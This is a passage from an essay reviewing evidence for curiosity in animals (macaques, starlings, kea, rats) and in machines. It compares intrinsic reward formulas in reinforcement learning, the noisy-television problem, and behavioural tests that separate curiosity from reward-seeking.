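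Harlow's monkeys may not all have been after information, though. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues note in *To know or not to know?* (2024) that monkeys in such experiments kept solving puzzles for many days. A monkey that can already open the device has little left to learn from it, so the later sessions look more like interest than curiosity. Perhaps monkeys also just enjoy moving latches. If so, they might have learned the right order as a by-product.

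### Four reasons to look

An animal might inspect something because it is curious, but it might also do so by reflex, because it likes new things, or because it needs the information to get a reward. The table gives a behaviour that would distinguish each cause from the others. The examples use a box that the animal has seen many times, but whose contents change from day to day.

| Why the animal looks | Behaviour that the other motives wouldn't predict |
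|---|---|
| Reflexive orienting | Turns towards a sudden noise, but won't do anything to hear it again |
| Attraction to novelty | Chooses a picture it has never seen over the box, although the box would tell it more |
| Information-seeking for a later reward | Looks in the box only when it is about to make a choice that depends on the contents |
| Curiosity | Gives up food to look in the box, although it can never use or obtain what is inside |

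Orienting can include changes in pupil size and breathing, and it fades quickly when the stimulus is repeated. An animal attracted to novelty also acts to bring about something new. Ajuwon and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to shift their gaze in whichever way produced new pictures, although this earned them nothing extra. Rats in a maze with two arms tend to choose the one they didn't visit last. This preference largely disappears if both arms soon lead to the same place, so the rats seem to want a different place and not just a different turn.

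Capuchin monkeys seem to be among the animals that investigate mainly for practical gain. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations in the Absence of a Direct Reward?* describes experiments with a machine that certain objects activated. The monkeys regularly put objects on the machine when this could bring them food. They stopped when no immediate food was available, even though testing an object would have shown them which one to use on the next trial.

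Even an animal that sought information only for practical reasons should have done more than this, since the information would soon have helped it get a grape. But in the final experiment, monkeys that had tested one of the two objects still chose between them at random. If they couldn't learn from the result of a test, they had no reason to test the objects, however curious they were.

### Early news about water

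In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two rhesus macaques could choose whether to find out in advance how large a drink of water they would get. Two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. A few seconds later it got either a large or a small drink, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. During the wait, one colour produced a symbol whose shape showed which drink was coming, while the other produced a symbol whose shape was random.

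One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always. The information didn't bring them more water, but it might have helped them prepare to swish the water around and enjoy it more. The experimenters therefore added a second symbol that always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived, so that the monkey's choice affected only whether it found out immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys still preferred to find out immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

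The experimenters also recorded from 47 midbrain neurons that probably release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. These neurons fired more when a monkey learned that a large drink was coming, and also when it saw the target that meant information was coming. The response to this target was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information (p = 0.02). In the other monkey, it was stronger in sessions where the monkey chose information more often (p = 0.02).

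The recordings are good evidence that the monkeys valued the informative target, but not that they valued it for the information. As Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge, the signal for a large drink may have become rewarding in itself because water reliably followed it. In that case, the informative target would have attracted the monkeys because it sometimes produced this signal.

This explanation works if a certain large drink appeals to the monkey more than twice as much as an even chance of one, even though the informative colour produces the symbol for a small drink just as often. Suppose a symbol's appeal is the square of the probability that a large drink follows it. The two informative symbols then have appeals of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. A random symbol leaves the probability at one half, so its appeal is only 0.25. A monkey that followed this rule would choose the informative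 colour even if it didn't care about information.

A related explanation is that waiting for a drink is pleasant once the animal knows it is coming. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops this idea and discusses a later experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka that seemed to support the view that monkeys value information itself. Monkeys chose between targets that led to an informative symbol always, half the time or never, and they preferred more information to less. Some of their neurons responded differently to the same symbol depending on whether the monkey had been sure of getting an informative one. This looks like a signal for getting more or less information than expected, but if surprise makes the pleasure of waiting stronger, the same pattern could appear in a brain that puts no value on information. *The neural encoding of information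 prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports brain recordings from people that fit both explanations.

The monkeys in the 2009 experiment also gave up nothing for the information. Blanchard and colleagues (2015) offered monkeys gambles in which they could trade some water to learn early whether they had won. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys accepted up to 25% less water to find out early, and they were more curious when the stakes were higher. A bigger prize doesn't make the result of a gamble more informative, so the effect of the stakes fits rather well with the idea that the monkeys liked good news. But it isn't decisive, since people also tend to be more curious about things that matter to them.

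### Birds that pay with most of their food

Ajuwon and colleagues report that starlings and pigeons choose to learn early whether food is coming, even when the option that tells them yields a fifth as much food as the alternative. In the experiments they review, an animal chooses between two options, each followed by a short delay and then either food or nothing. The informative option signals immediately which it will be, but the animal can't change the outcome or use the signal to get more food. In a 2015 experiment by Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, starlings strongly preferred the informative option and, like monkeys, valued the information more when it came earlier.

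Suppose the informative option brings food 10% of the time and the other option 50% of the time. Over 100 choices, a bird that always chooses the informative option gets about 10 meals instead of 50. If the amount of food an animal gives up for information measured its curiosity, starlings would appear much more curious than macaques.

The squaring rule can't explain such a large sacrifice, since it values the informative option at 0.1 and the other at 0.25. But a bird that ignored the signal that no food is coming could make this choice. It would associate the informative option with a signal that is always followed by food, and the other with a signal that is followed by food half the time, so it would prefer the informative option even though its good signal is rare.

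Ignoring bad news would make sense in the wild, where a bird that learns no food is coming can look elsewhere instead of waiting. In the laboratory, it has to sit through the delay. The preference may therefore come from a way of valuing options that usually helps the bird find more food, even though the information is useless in this experiment. That wouldn't by itself show that the bird isn't curious, because a motive that evolved for its usefulness can still work without any thought of use, just as people enjoy sweet drinks that contain no calories. But the starlings show that an animal may give up food for useless information because of a simpler motive than curiosity, and the same could be true of monkeys that accept less water.

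Researchers can test whether an animal wants information or is only attracted to signals of food by removing any noticeable signal for food. Ajuwon and colleagues cite several experiments in which pigeons did not seek information when the only clear signal was that no food was coming. An animal that wanted to end its uncertainty should have sought this signal too. Rats, however, preferred the informative option even without a noticeable signal for food. This is some evidence that they wanted to know whether food was coming, although a rat could also learn that the absence of a signal means food and find that absence rewarding.

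Goldfish showed no preference for the informative option. The experimenters suggested that ordinary conditioning, which goldfish share with birds and mammals, may not be enough to produce the preference, and that species which show it have a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty. But conditioning predicts a preference only if the animal gives extra weight to signals that food is certain or ignores signals that no food is coming. If a symbol's appeal to a goldfish is proportional to the chance of food, the fish should find both options equally attractive when they give the same amount of food on average.

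### Paying to learn what might have been

Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, require three things before they call an animal curious. It must give up some reward for information, the information must bring no immediate or strategic benefit, and the animal must be willing to give up more reward when there is more information to gain.

The amount of information in the result of a gamble depends on how uncertain it was. If the chance of winning is *p*, then

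information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The result of a gamble carries 1 bit of information when the chance of winning is even, and about 0.47 bits when it is 90% or 10%. A curious animal should therefore give up the most to learn the result of an even gamble.

Unfortunately, an animal that merely likes good news might do the same. Under the squaring rule, the informative option has an average appeal of *p*, since the good signal appears with probability *p* and is worth 1. The uninformative option has an appeal of *p*². The difference is

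*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a chance of either 90% or 10%. It also peaks at an even chance, so finding that payment rises with the amount of information doesn't rule out the simpler motive when the signal announces a coming reward.

Wang and Hayden offered macaques information about what each monkey would have received if it had chosen differently, which did not help it predict its next drink. The monkeys gave up some of their reward to get this information, and Nagel reports that they gave up more the closer the odds of the gamble were to even. A monkey that simply liked looking at the symbol for a large prize should have given up the most when that symbol was most likely to appear. The rise towards even odds is therefore much better evidence of curiosity here than it would be if the information were about an upcoming reward.

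The monkeys may not have considered the information useless. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* reports that macaques learn from the reward an unchosen option would have given, and choose better when the same options come up again. A macaque might therefore have a general habit of checking unchosen options because it often helps. The habit is no use if each gamble is independent of the last, but the monkey has to learn that. An experimenter could test whether a monkey gives up less for the information as it gains experience with gambles in which checking never helps.

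The result may also be specific to the task. In *For the Sake of Curiosity*, Haseltine gave humans, capuchins and rhesus macaques a gambling task with three options, some of which let them see the counterfactual outcome. Only the humans collected this information at a rate different from chance. When the monkeys had to choose between the information and a larger or smaller reward, only the difference in reward predicted their choices. Different procedures may explain the disagreement, but it is too early to treat curiosity about counterfactual outcomes as an established trait of macaques.

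### Looking for an explanation

Gambling experiments measure curiosity about a result that the experimenter has hidden. Another approach is to show an animal something that shouldn't happen and see whether it investigates. In *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?*, Völter, Lambert and Huber (2020) suggest three criteria for such tests. The event must contradict what the animal already knows, so an object that is merely new isn't enough. The investigation must not directly earn a reward, and it must be able to reveal more about what went wrong.

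How human infants explore an object can depend on what surprised them about it. In experiments by Stahl and Feigenson, some infants saw a toy car seem to roll off the edge of a surface without falling, and others saw it seem to pass through a solid barrier. The first group tended to drop the car, and the second tended to bang it. A general increase in excitement would explain more handling in both groups, but not why they handled the car differently.

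The best-known experiment with great apes found no sign that they investigate why an object behaves unexpectedly. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii (2001) trained chimpanzees to stand a block upright for food, then secretly replaced it with an identical-looking block that couldn't stand because its weight was in the wrong place. Of 18 five-year-old children given the same task, about 61% inspected the bottom of the faulty block at least once, and two asked why it wouldn't stand. The chimpanzees didn't inspect it. The experimenters suggested that only humans may take an intrinsic interest in why objects behave as they do.

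Völter and colleagues point out several problems with this conclusion. The children had been told that the aim was to make the block stand, whereas the chimpanzees had learned the movements gradually over about 20 sessions. When the block fell over, a chimpanzee might have thought its own movements were at fault. The chimpanzees had also come across faulty blocks before, with slightly slanted ends, and explored those about as much as the children did. This may have made them less interested in the later blocks, although they may have explored the slanted ones only because they looked new.

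The food was a further problem. The chimpanzees got none when a block wouldn't stand, so they lacked both an explanation and their usual reward. If they had examined the block, they could have been trying to get the food back.

Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, solved this problem by giving the reward whether or not the mechanism worked. They trained 17 kea, large parrots from New Zealand, to push a tool into a box. This moved an arm out from under a tray, which dropped a piece of peanut. In some later trials, the experimenter secretly disconnected the arm, so the tray stayed up, and put the peanut in the usual place by hand. When the mechanism worked, the experimenter pretended to place the peanut, so that the bird saw much the same actions either way. The bird then had 30 seconds to look into the side of the box.

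Fifteen of the 17 kea looked at least once, but they were no more likely to look when the mechanism had failed (p = 0.94). The experiment also included 31 three-year-olds, with stickers instead of peanuts. Only 15 looked inside, but those who did tended to look more after a failure. This difference was not quite significant in the planned comparison (p = 0.084). It was significant in two unplanned analyses, one of the number of looks (p = 0.036) and one of whether children looked at all while the experimenter was out of the room (p = 0.035).

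The difference between children and kea therefore isn't very firm evidence about either species. The children had also heard an explanation of the box. When the box failed, they saw an adult open it and move the sticker, while in ordinary trials the adult only pointed to where the sticker had landed. Some of the children might have looked inside because of what the adult did.

The kea may be curious about everything, in which case a broken mechanism would add little to their curiosity. They may also just like peeking. In an earlier experiment, kea had to find food hidden in one of two tubes by peeking in. Even after they had seen which tube held the food, they went on looking into both ends of both tubes. Smith and colleagues suggest making it harder to look, since a bird that looks at everything when looking is easy might save its effort for what it doesn't understand. They also want a separate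 measure of whether kea notice the failure, because a bird can't be curious about a failure it hasn't noticed.

Studies of other animals have had more positive results, but these can also be explained without curiosity. Kakariki, which are small New Zealand parakeets, explored a familiar ball more when a weight inside changed how it rolled than when its colour or shape was new, but they might just have enjoyed the way it rolled. Dogs played more with a ball that had appeared to move in an impossible way than with one that had behaved normally, but the strange event might just have made them more alert.

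### Correction and curiosity

A kea that expected the tray to drop could detect a mismatch when it doesn't. That would be enough for the second half of the sign, but not for curiosity, because the kea could respond in several ways. It might push the tool again, harder, as the zebrafish larvae did when their swimming stopped working, or it might lower its estimate of how well pushing works. Both responses are corrections, which reduce an error that has already occurred. The kea might instead look inside the box, which is a new action it takes because it doesn't know what it will find.

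To be curious, an animal must choose some actions because their results are uncertain. An experiment on people by Hsee and Ruan, which Nagel describes, shows how to test this. Participants waited in a room with 30 trick pens. Stickers showed that ten would give a painful electric shock when clicked, ten would not, and ten might. In four minutes, people clicked an average of about 4.2 of the uncertain pens, 1.7 of the safe ones and 1.0 of those sure to give a shock.

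People can compare the result of every click with what they expected, whether the pen is safe, painful or uncertain, so clicking pens and registering the results is not enough to show curiosity. Only the preference for the uncertain pens suggests it, because people who wanted to avoid pain would have clicked the safe pens, and people who wanted strong sensations would have clicked the painful ones.

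An animal can also show curiosity without acting spontaneously. In the experiments with macaques, the appearance of the targets prompted every choice. The evidence of curiosity is which target the monkeys chose and what they gave up for it. Conversely, the tethered flies turn without prompting and detect when the feedback is wrong, but those experiments haven't shown that they turn more when they are less sure what will happen.

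### Do animals want to know?

Nagel argues that an animal that seeks information for its own sake wants knowledge, though this is debatable. Some of her evidence is about exploration that competes with other needs. Rats that had not eaten for 24 hours ignored food in their cage until they had explored their fresh bedding. Other rats crossed an electrified floor to reach new areas when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Octopuses touched plastic toys just as often when they were full as when they were hungry, but hunger made them more likely to handle real food, so they probably weren't mistaking the toys for food.

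The octopuses are the most convincing of these examples. A rat might explore new bedding before eating because something dangerous could be hiding in it, and a caged rat might cross a painful floor because it is looking for a way out. Neither rat would need to want information for its own sake.

Nagel's main argument is that a curious animal seeks knowledge rather than information in the engineer's sense, because a screen of random static contains a great deal of such information but soon becomes boring. She takes knowledge to be a state that an animal can be in only if what the state represents is true. She proposes that curiosity works as an appetite for surprise. Animals learn largely by correcting wrong predictions, so an animal that finds surprise rewarding will keep putting itself in situations where it learns. On her view, it thereby seeks knowledge, much as a hungry animal seeks nourishment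 without knowing anything about nutrition.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that many animals are curious, but argues that an animal can't want something of which it has no concept. A bee may have concepts of food and home, but surely not of knowledge. On his account, a lost bee's curiosity is directed at a question, such as where the hive is, and not at its own state of mind. The question makes the bee fly in loops, which tend to produce an answer. Similarly, fear makes an animal run away and so become safe, although the animal needn't represent safety.

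Carruthers later accepted that this leaves out how animals get better at satisfying their curiosity. Finding an answer can reinforce whatever led to it only if something in the animal registers that it has found one. He now thinks animals have signals that amount to "not known" and "learning is happening". An unfamiliar toy might prompt a cat to pounce, pat and chase all at once, and this indecision could itself signal that the cat doesn't know what the toy is.

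Nagel replies that a false answer would end the indecision just as well as a true one, and an animal that became confident without becoming more accurate would gain little from its curiosity. She also thinks Carruthers makes curiosity too passive. A hungry rat with food in plain sight isn't stuck between competing responses, yet it goes off to search its bedding. And someone can become more and more curious about a sealed envelope, although it has looked the same for three days.

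The envelope is a problem for Nagel too, since it isn't surprising either. She would presumably say that the person expects a surprise when it is opened. But that explanation doesn't fit the macaques that chose early news about their water well. Without the news, the size of the drink would have surprised them just as much a few seconds later, so the news only brought the surprise forward. An appetite for surprise explains their choice only if they were also impatient, whereas a dislike of not knowing explains it directly. The monkeys that gave up some reward to see counterfactual results fit Nagel's account better, because they would otherwise never have had that surprise.

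Those monkeys could also help to test whether animals want knowledge or only an answer. They had no way to check what the other option would have given them, so they would probably have kept giving up reward to see the results even if an experimenter had made them up. Nagel could say that the experimenter had cheated them, and Carruthers that they had got the belief they wanted, but their behaviour would be the same on either view. To test the difference, an experimenter could first let the monkeys learn, in gambles they could check, that one screen was always right and another was wrong a quarter of the time. If they then gave up more reward to see the accurate screen when the information was useless, that would show that they preferred being right to merely having an answer.

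## What shows that a machine is curious?

Nobody can open up a macaque and read what it finds rewarding, but an engineer can often do this with a machine. Many machines that explore use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn as much as possible of a number, the reward. This usually measures success at an outside task, so, as Oudeyer, Lopes and colleagues point out, an engineer has to write a new reward for every new task. A machine can also compute an intrinsic reward from its own predictions or knowledge. Engineers often add the two:

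total reward = outside reward + β × intrinsic reward

Here β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Reading the program doesn't show whether the machine is curious, because engineers have used "curiosity" for formulas that produce very different behaviour.

### Five intrinsic rewards

The simplest formula rewards prediction error. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, and Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as

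reward = distance between predicted and actual next observation

This turns the sign into a reward, because the machine gets more reward when the feedback differs more from its prediction. It also fits the assumption that agents learn by making exploratory actions and then evaluating the effects on their senses, which Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, find throughout research on robots that learn by themselves. Unlike a fly, which acts to remove an error it detects in its course, this machine looks for places where its errors are large. Its model of the world learns from those errors and makes them smaller, so the machine should move on once it has learned what it can from a place.

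Novelty rewards depend on how rarely the machine has seen something. One version is

reward = −log₂(share of past observations that were the same)

A machine rewarded for rare observations gets 1 bit for a view that made up half of its past observations, and 6 bits for one that made up a sixty-fourth. Another version gives a reward of 1/√(*N* + 1) for something the machine has seen *N* times before, so the reward is 1 the first time and 0.5 the fourth. Machines with these rewards spread their visits widely, and will go to a rarely visited corner even if they can already predict exactly what is there.

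In a second proposal from 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement, or learning progress:

reward = error before learning from an observation − error after

A machine with this reward goes where its predictions are getting better, and leaves both what it has mastered and what it can't master.

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the machine's beliefs. If *p* is the probability of each possible outcome according to the machine, then

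reward = sum over outcomes of *p*(before) × log₂(*p*(before) ÷ *p*(after))

Suppose a machine watches coin tosses and estimates the chance of heads from its tally, plus one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. After one head and one tail, its estimate is 0.5. Another head raises the estimate to 0.6, an information gain of about 0.03 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, another head raises the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.505, a gain of less than 0.0001 bits. The surprise of the toss, −log₂ 0.5, is 1 bit both times. A machine that seeks surprise, which is a form of prediction error, would therefore keep watching the coin, while one that seeks information gain would soon stop.

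Empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues used to measure an agent's control in a maze, can also serve as a reward. The machine then gets more reward where its choice of actions could carry more information about what it later observes. A room with four buttons that each light a different lamp offers log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a room with no working buttons offers none. The machine would stay near the buttons, and would get just as much reward after learning what they all do. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that empowerment can model human exploration very well, but sets it aside in favour of rewards that aim to improve a model of the environment. Under the definition of curiosity as motivation to gain information for its own sake, empowerment isn't curiosity, although a machine may learn a lot while seeking control.

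*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) similarly reserves "curiosity" for rewards based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, and puts rewards for visiting rarely seen places in a separate family. This is a sensible way to classify formulas, but it is less useful for classifying behaviour, since people often seem to follow novelty.

### The noisy television

Suppose a machine can watch a screen of random dots or work on a puzzle. It can never learn to predict the dots, but it gets better at predicting the puzzle.

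| Visit | Error at the screen | Error at the puzzle | Progress at the screen | Progress at the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

A machine that seeks prediction error earns 3.0 from three visits to the screen and 1.4 from three visits to the puzzle, and the gap widens with every further visit, so it stays at the screen. Researchers call this failure the noisy-television problem. A machine that seeks learning progress has to try both, but then chooses the puzzle, and will look for something else once it can learn nothing more from the puzzle.

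Schmidhuber's second formula was already an attempt to avoid this problem. In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built a system that divided its possible situations into regions and estimated how fast its prediction errors were falling in each. They tested it on an AIBO, a robot dog, in a baby's playpen, where the robot discovered how its body worked and what it could do with the objects around it. According to Jacquey and colleagues, the robot had few sensors and actions, and the method was hard to scale up. Burda and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2018 with a large-scale test of prediction-error curiosity that included a version in which the machine could change the channel on a television.

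A simple program could avoid the television and choose the puzzle by storing the last two errors from each source and picking the source whose error fell more. But progress is harder to measure when the errors vary by chance. If three visits to the television gave errors of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, the program would calculate progress of 0.3 and then −0.4, although it had learned nothing.

Falling error can also be a poor guide to learning. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) point out in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* that a model's errors sometimes stay level for a long time and then drop abruptly. If the errors at the puzzle were 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and then 0.1, a machine that seeks learning progress might give up just before it would have solved the puzzle.

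### Learning to ignore the screen

Several older methods change what the machine predicts. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns to guess which action came between two successive views, and keeps only the features that help it guess. Its reward is its prediction error on those features, so it should ignore random dots that have nothing to do with its actions. Random network distillation runs each view through a fixed, randomly generated network and trains a second network to imitate the output. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar views, but a screen that never repeats may always be unfamiliar.

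A third method trains several models and rewards the machine for going where their predictions differ. *CIG* (2026) explains that the predictions converge for noise but still differ for what the models haven't yet learned. At the screen, for instance, the models might all predict the same average grey. They would all be wrong, but the machine would get no reward because their predictions matched. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train several models.

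Recent work has returned to learning progress and tried to measure it better. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trains a second network to predict how large the error would have been before the model's last update. The reward is this expected error minus the current error, which smooths out chance variation between individual errors.

In Hou and colleagues' first test, a picture of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and for a while rewarded the random digits more. They also tested their machine in a simulated maze with 2,176 positions. One version had a wall of random dots, and another had an idle action that replaced the machine's view with a random photograph. The machine visited an average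 of about 1,350 positions across these two versions and one without noise, roughly 8% more than the next best method.

Another of their tests shows a possible drawback of ignoring noise. A simulated car had to explore a valley, and an extra control could freeze the car and feed it random readings. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the car reached, averaged over five runs.

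| Reward | Without random readings | With random readings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the machine affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise lowered the learning-progress reward's scores the least, but without noise it scored well below the other two. With noise, it led disagreement by about 6 points, but its own results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The evidence that it resists noise better than simple prediction error is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats disagreement.

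Bhaskara and Wang keep prediction error but subtract the part that the machine can't get rid of:

reward = current error − estimated lowest achievable error

With an accurate estimate, the machine would get a reward of 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 for every visit to the screen, and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for successive visits to the puzzle. A second network learns the estimate, and can do so early because it is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn to predict it. In a small simulated grid with both learnable and random squares, this reward produced a more accurate model in less time than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The estimate also includes errors that the model is too limited to remove, so the machine would lose interest in anything beyond its ability, much as a person might lose interest in a lecture in a language they don't know.

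Blad and colleagues instead look for learning in the model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Each observation pushes these numbers in some direction. Pushes from noise tend to cancel out over time, while pushes from something learnable add up. The reward is high when an observation affects parameters that have been moving steadily. In one experiment, the program chose among four groups of pictures whose labels were 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% random. When prediction error was the reward, the program spent far too much time on the noisiest group, and its overall errors during training were 23% larger than with random choice. The new reward avoided this problem but did no better than random choice.

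The new reward helped more in a simulated building where the machine could see only a small area in front of it and earned an outside reward for reaching the last room. Turning round revealed walls and doors that the machine could not predict from its previous view, so the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept rewarding it for turning. With six rooms, this reward was hardly better than no intrinsic reward, while the new one still got the machine to the goal. Turning was in effect like watching a television that showed unpredictable images, though a machine with a better memory for rooms might not have found the views random at all.

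### An alarm that may never ring

Things other than noise can also distract a machine. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a device with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the machine must choose permanently between two modes. In one, the device reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In the other, the display stays on and shows a digit that depends on which button the machine presses, in a colour that varies at random. The machine already knows the rule for the display, so it can't learn anything from watching it. It will notice the alarm in either mode, but if it chooses the display, it can never be sure that a silent alarm won't ring later, however long it waits.

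Someone curious about the device should ask about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that machines that perfectly maximise any of several standard rewards choose the display instead. Over any period of at least 64 steps, a novelty count favours the display because it keeps producing a wider range of observations. A reward for surprise favours it because its colours are random. Empowerment favours it because the buttons control the digit, which is worth 1 bit each time the display changes. The empowerment result shows that seeking influence can conflict with seeking answers, though it is hardly a failure of empowerment, since the machine gets the influence it was built to seek.

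Some rewards for changes in belief can also be larger when a machine gets less information in stages than when it gets all of it at once. Suppose the reward is the size of each change in the probability that the machine gives to "yes". A machine that learns the answer immediately goes from 0.5 to 1 and earns 0.5. A machine that gets conflicting evidence might go from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and then to 0.8 again, earning 0.9 without learning the answer. Viteri and colleagues show that total information gain avoids such mistakes when the number of possibilities is finite and later gains count as much as early ones.

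These proofs are about which behaviour earns the most reward, and a real program may never find that behaviour. Still, they show that an observer can't infer curiosity just from learning that a machine has an intrinsic reward, even if the reward works as its designers intended.

### People who explore the random part

Treating getting stuck on noise as a sign of false curiosity assumes that a creature that really wanted to know things would leave. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do leave.

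Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking one of three discs under each picture. Three of the pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. A short path led to one of the goals. A region of 50 pictures lay off this path. In this region, two of the discs led to another picture in the region at random, and the third led back to the path. The experimenters made reaching the other two goals so unlikely that each participant would reach the same goal all five times. This goal was worth 2 francs for some participants and 3 or 4 for others.

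The 57 people in the analysis were drawn to the random region even before they had found a goal. Those who found the 2-franc goal spent the most time there later, and their searches did not get shorter from round to round. They had good reason to keep looking, because they knew better goals existed. But some of those who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random region, although they had nothing better to find. They weren't simply lost, since 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly in a test at the end.

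The researchers then fitted several reinforcement learners to the choices. A learner rewarded for novelty predicted most people's behaviour best, followed by one rewarded for information gain. The best learner predicted over 40% of choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance. Each learner with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the result as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think. They also excluded four people, three of them from the 4-franc group, who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average. The researchers assumed these people were inattentive. If they were fascinated instead, the experiment understates the attraction.

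So people can also be slow to leave a source of randomness, which makes lingering there weaker evidence against curiosity. However, unlike the dots on a noisy screen, each random picture was a distinct image that a person could recognise, and the participants chose when to move on. The researchers compare this to changing television channels or scrolling through videos on social media.

A person soon tires of static because one screenful looks much like another. A program that is rewarded for prediction error and compares every dot will treat each screenful as new. If it predicted only "more static", its error would fall to zero and it would stop watching, even with the same reward formula. Getting stuck on static may therefore be better evidence of how a machine classifies what it sees than of what its goal is.

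Human curiosity probably doesn't follow a single formula. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, reports that novelty explains people's exploration best in some tasks, and information gain or learning progress in others. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer et al., 2022) examines the role of both novelty and learning progress in people's free exploration. Combining motives may be a good strategy. In the simulations in *Merits of curiosity* (Gruaz et al., 2024), agents that sought both novelty and information gain always came close to the best possible performance. A machine that sometimes wastes time on noise could therefore have a sensible motive that works badly in that particular situation.

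A better sign of false curiosity would be a machine continuing to give something up for a source after determining from its own model that there is nothing to learn there. Even this is not decisive, since some people in the 4-franc group did something rather similar.

### Whose curiosity is it?

A sceptic might say that even a perfectly designed reward does not make a machine curious, because the reward is not the machine's own. An engineer wrote it, usually to make the machine explore so that it will succeed at some task.

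The usual reply is that evolution produced the animal's reward, for reasons that also had nothing to do with knowledge for its own sake. The 2023 review describes theories of this kind. Evolutionary success can be measured only across a population and over generations, so an individual can't use it to decide what to do next, but an internal reward for exploring can serve as a substitute. In some machine-learning studies, a process loosely similar to natural selection has produced rewards that resemble surprise, without an engineer writing the formula. According to the review, evolved rewards needn't have anything to do with curiosity, and these theories currently make few testable predictions.

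The origin of a machine's reward doesn't seem to determine whether the machine is curious. Two robots that run identical programs, one written by an engineer and the other produced by simulated evolution, would do the same things in every situation, and it would be odd to call only the second one curious. It also doesn't matter whether the designer had a further purpose. A father may give his daughter books to help her pass an exam, but she is still curious if she reads them because she wants to know what happens.

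The sceptic has a better argument if the reward exists only during training. An intrinsic reward may shape a program's behaviour, which is then fixed when the program is run. The program might still open every door it passes, but it would no longer register whether opening a door had taught it anything. In that case, any curiosity belonged to the learning process rather than to the finished machine. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

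A second difference is how exploration fits with the system's other needs. In the human experiment, people explored less when they had less to gain, whereas many machines have a fixed β. An engineer could make β depend on the machine's battery level or its chances of success, so this is a difference between particular systems, not between machines and animals in general.

### Curious, or looking for a later reward?

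A machine can explore thoroughly without any intrinsic reward if it starts with high estimates of the reward each option will give. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 10 coins for each of ten unopened boxes. It opens one, finds nothing and lowers its estimate for that box, so the other nine now have higher estimates. It will try them all, and an observer might easily call it curious. Modirshanechi and colleagues included a learner of this kind in their comparison, and it explained people's choices less well than the one that sought novelty.

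The table compares such a reward-seeker with a machine that has a learning-progress reward and can recalculate what it would gain.

| Test | Reward-seeker | Machine that seeks learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| It has already found the best possible outside reward | Stops exploring | Explores while it is still learning |
| This is the last round, so it can't use what it finds | Doesn't look | Looks if it can still learn |
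| It must pay to work on a useless puzzle | Refuses | Pays, but less as it improves |
| Someone teaches it the solution beforehand | Refuses, as before | Loses interest at once |

The amount of outside reward a machine should give up in the third test can be calculated. If β is 0.5 and the machine expects progress of 0.4 on the puzzle, a visit is worth 0.2 units of outside reward, so it should turn down a guaranteed 0.15 to visit the puzzle. Once its expected progress has fallen to 0.2, a visit is worth only 0.1 and it should take the 0.15 instead. A machine that seeks prediction error would give up as much as 0.5 for the random screen, however often it had seen it. Giving up reward for useless information is therefore not enough to show curiosity, and the amount given up also needs to fall as the machine learns.

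A machine that seeks only reward can pass the first three tests by habit if its training usually rewarded looking around. The macaques that gave up some reward to see what they might have won may have acted from a similar habit. In either case, the habit should gradually disappear after long experience of a world where information never leads to a reward, provided the machine can still learn.

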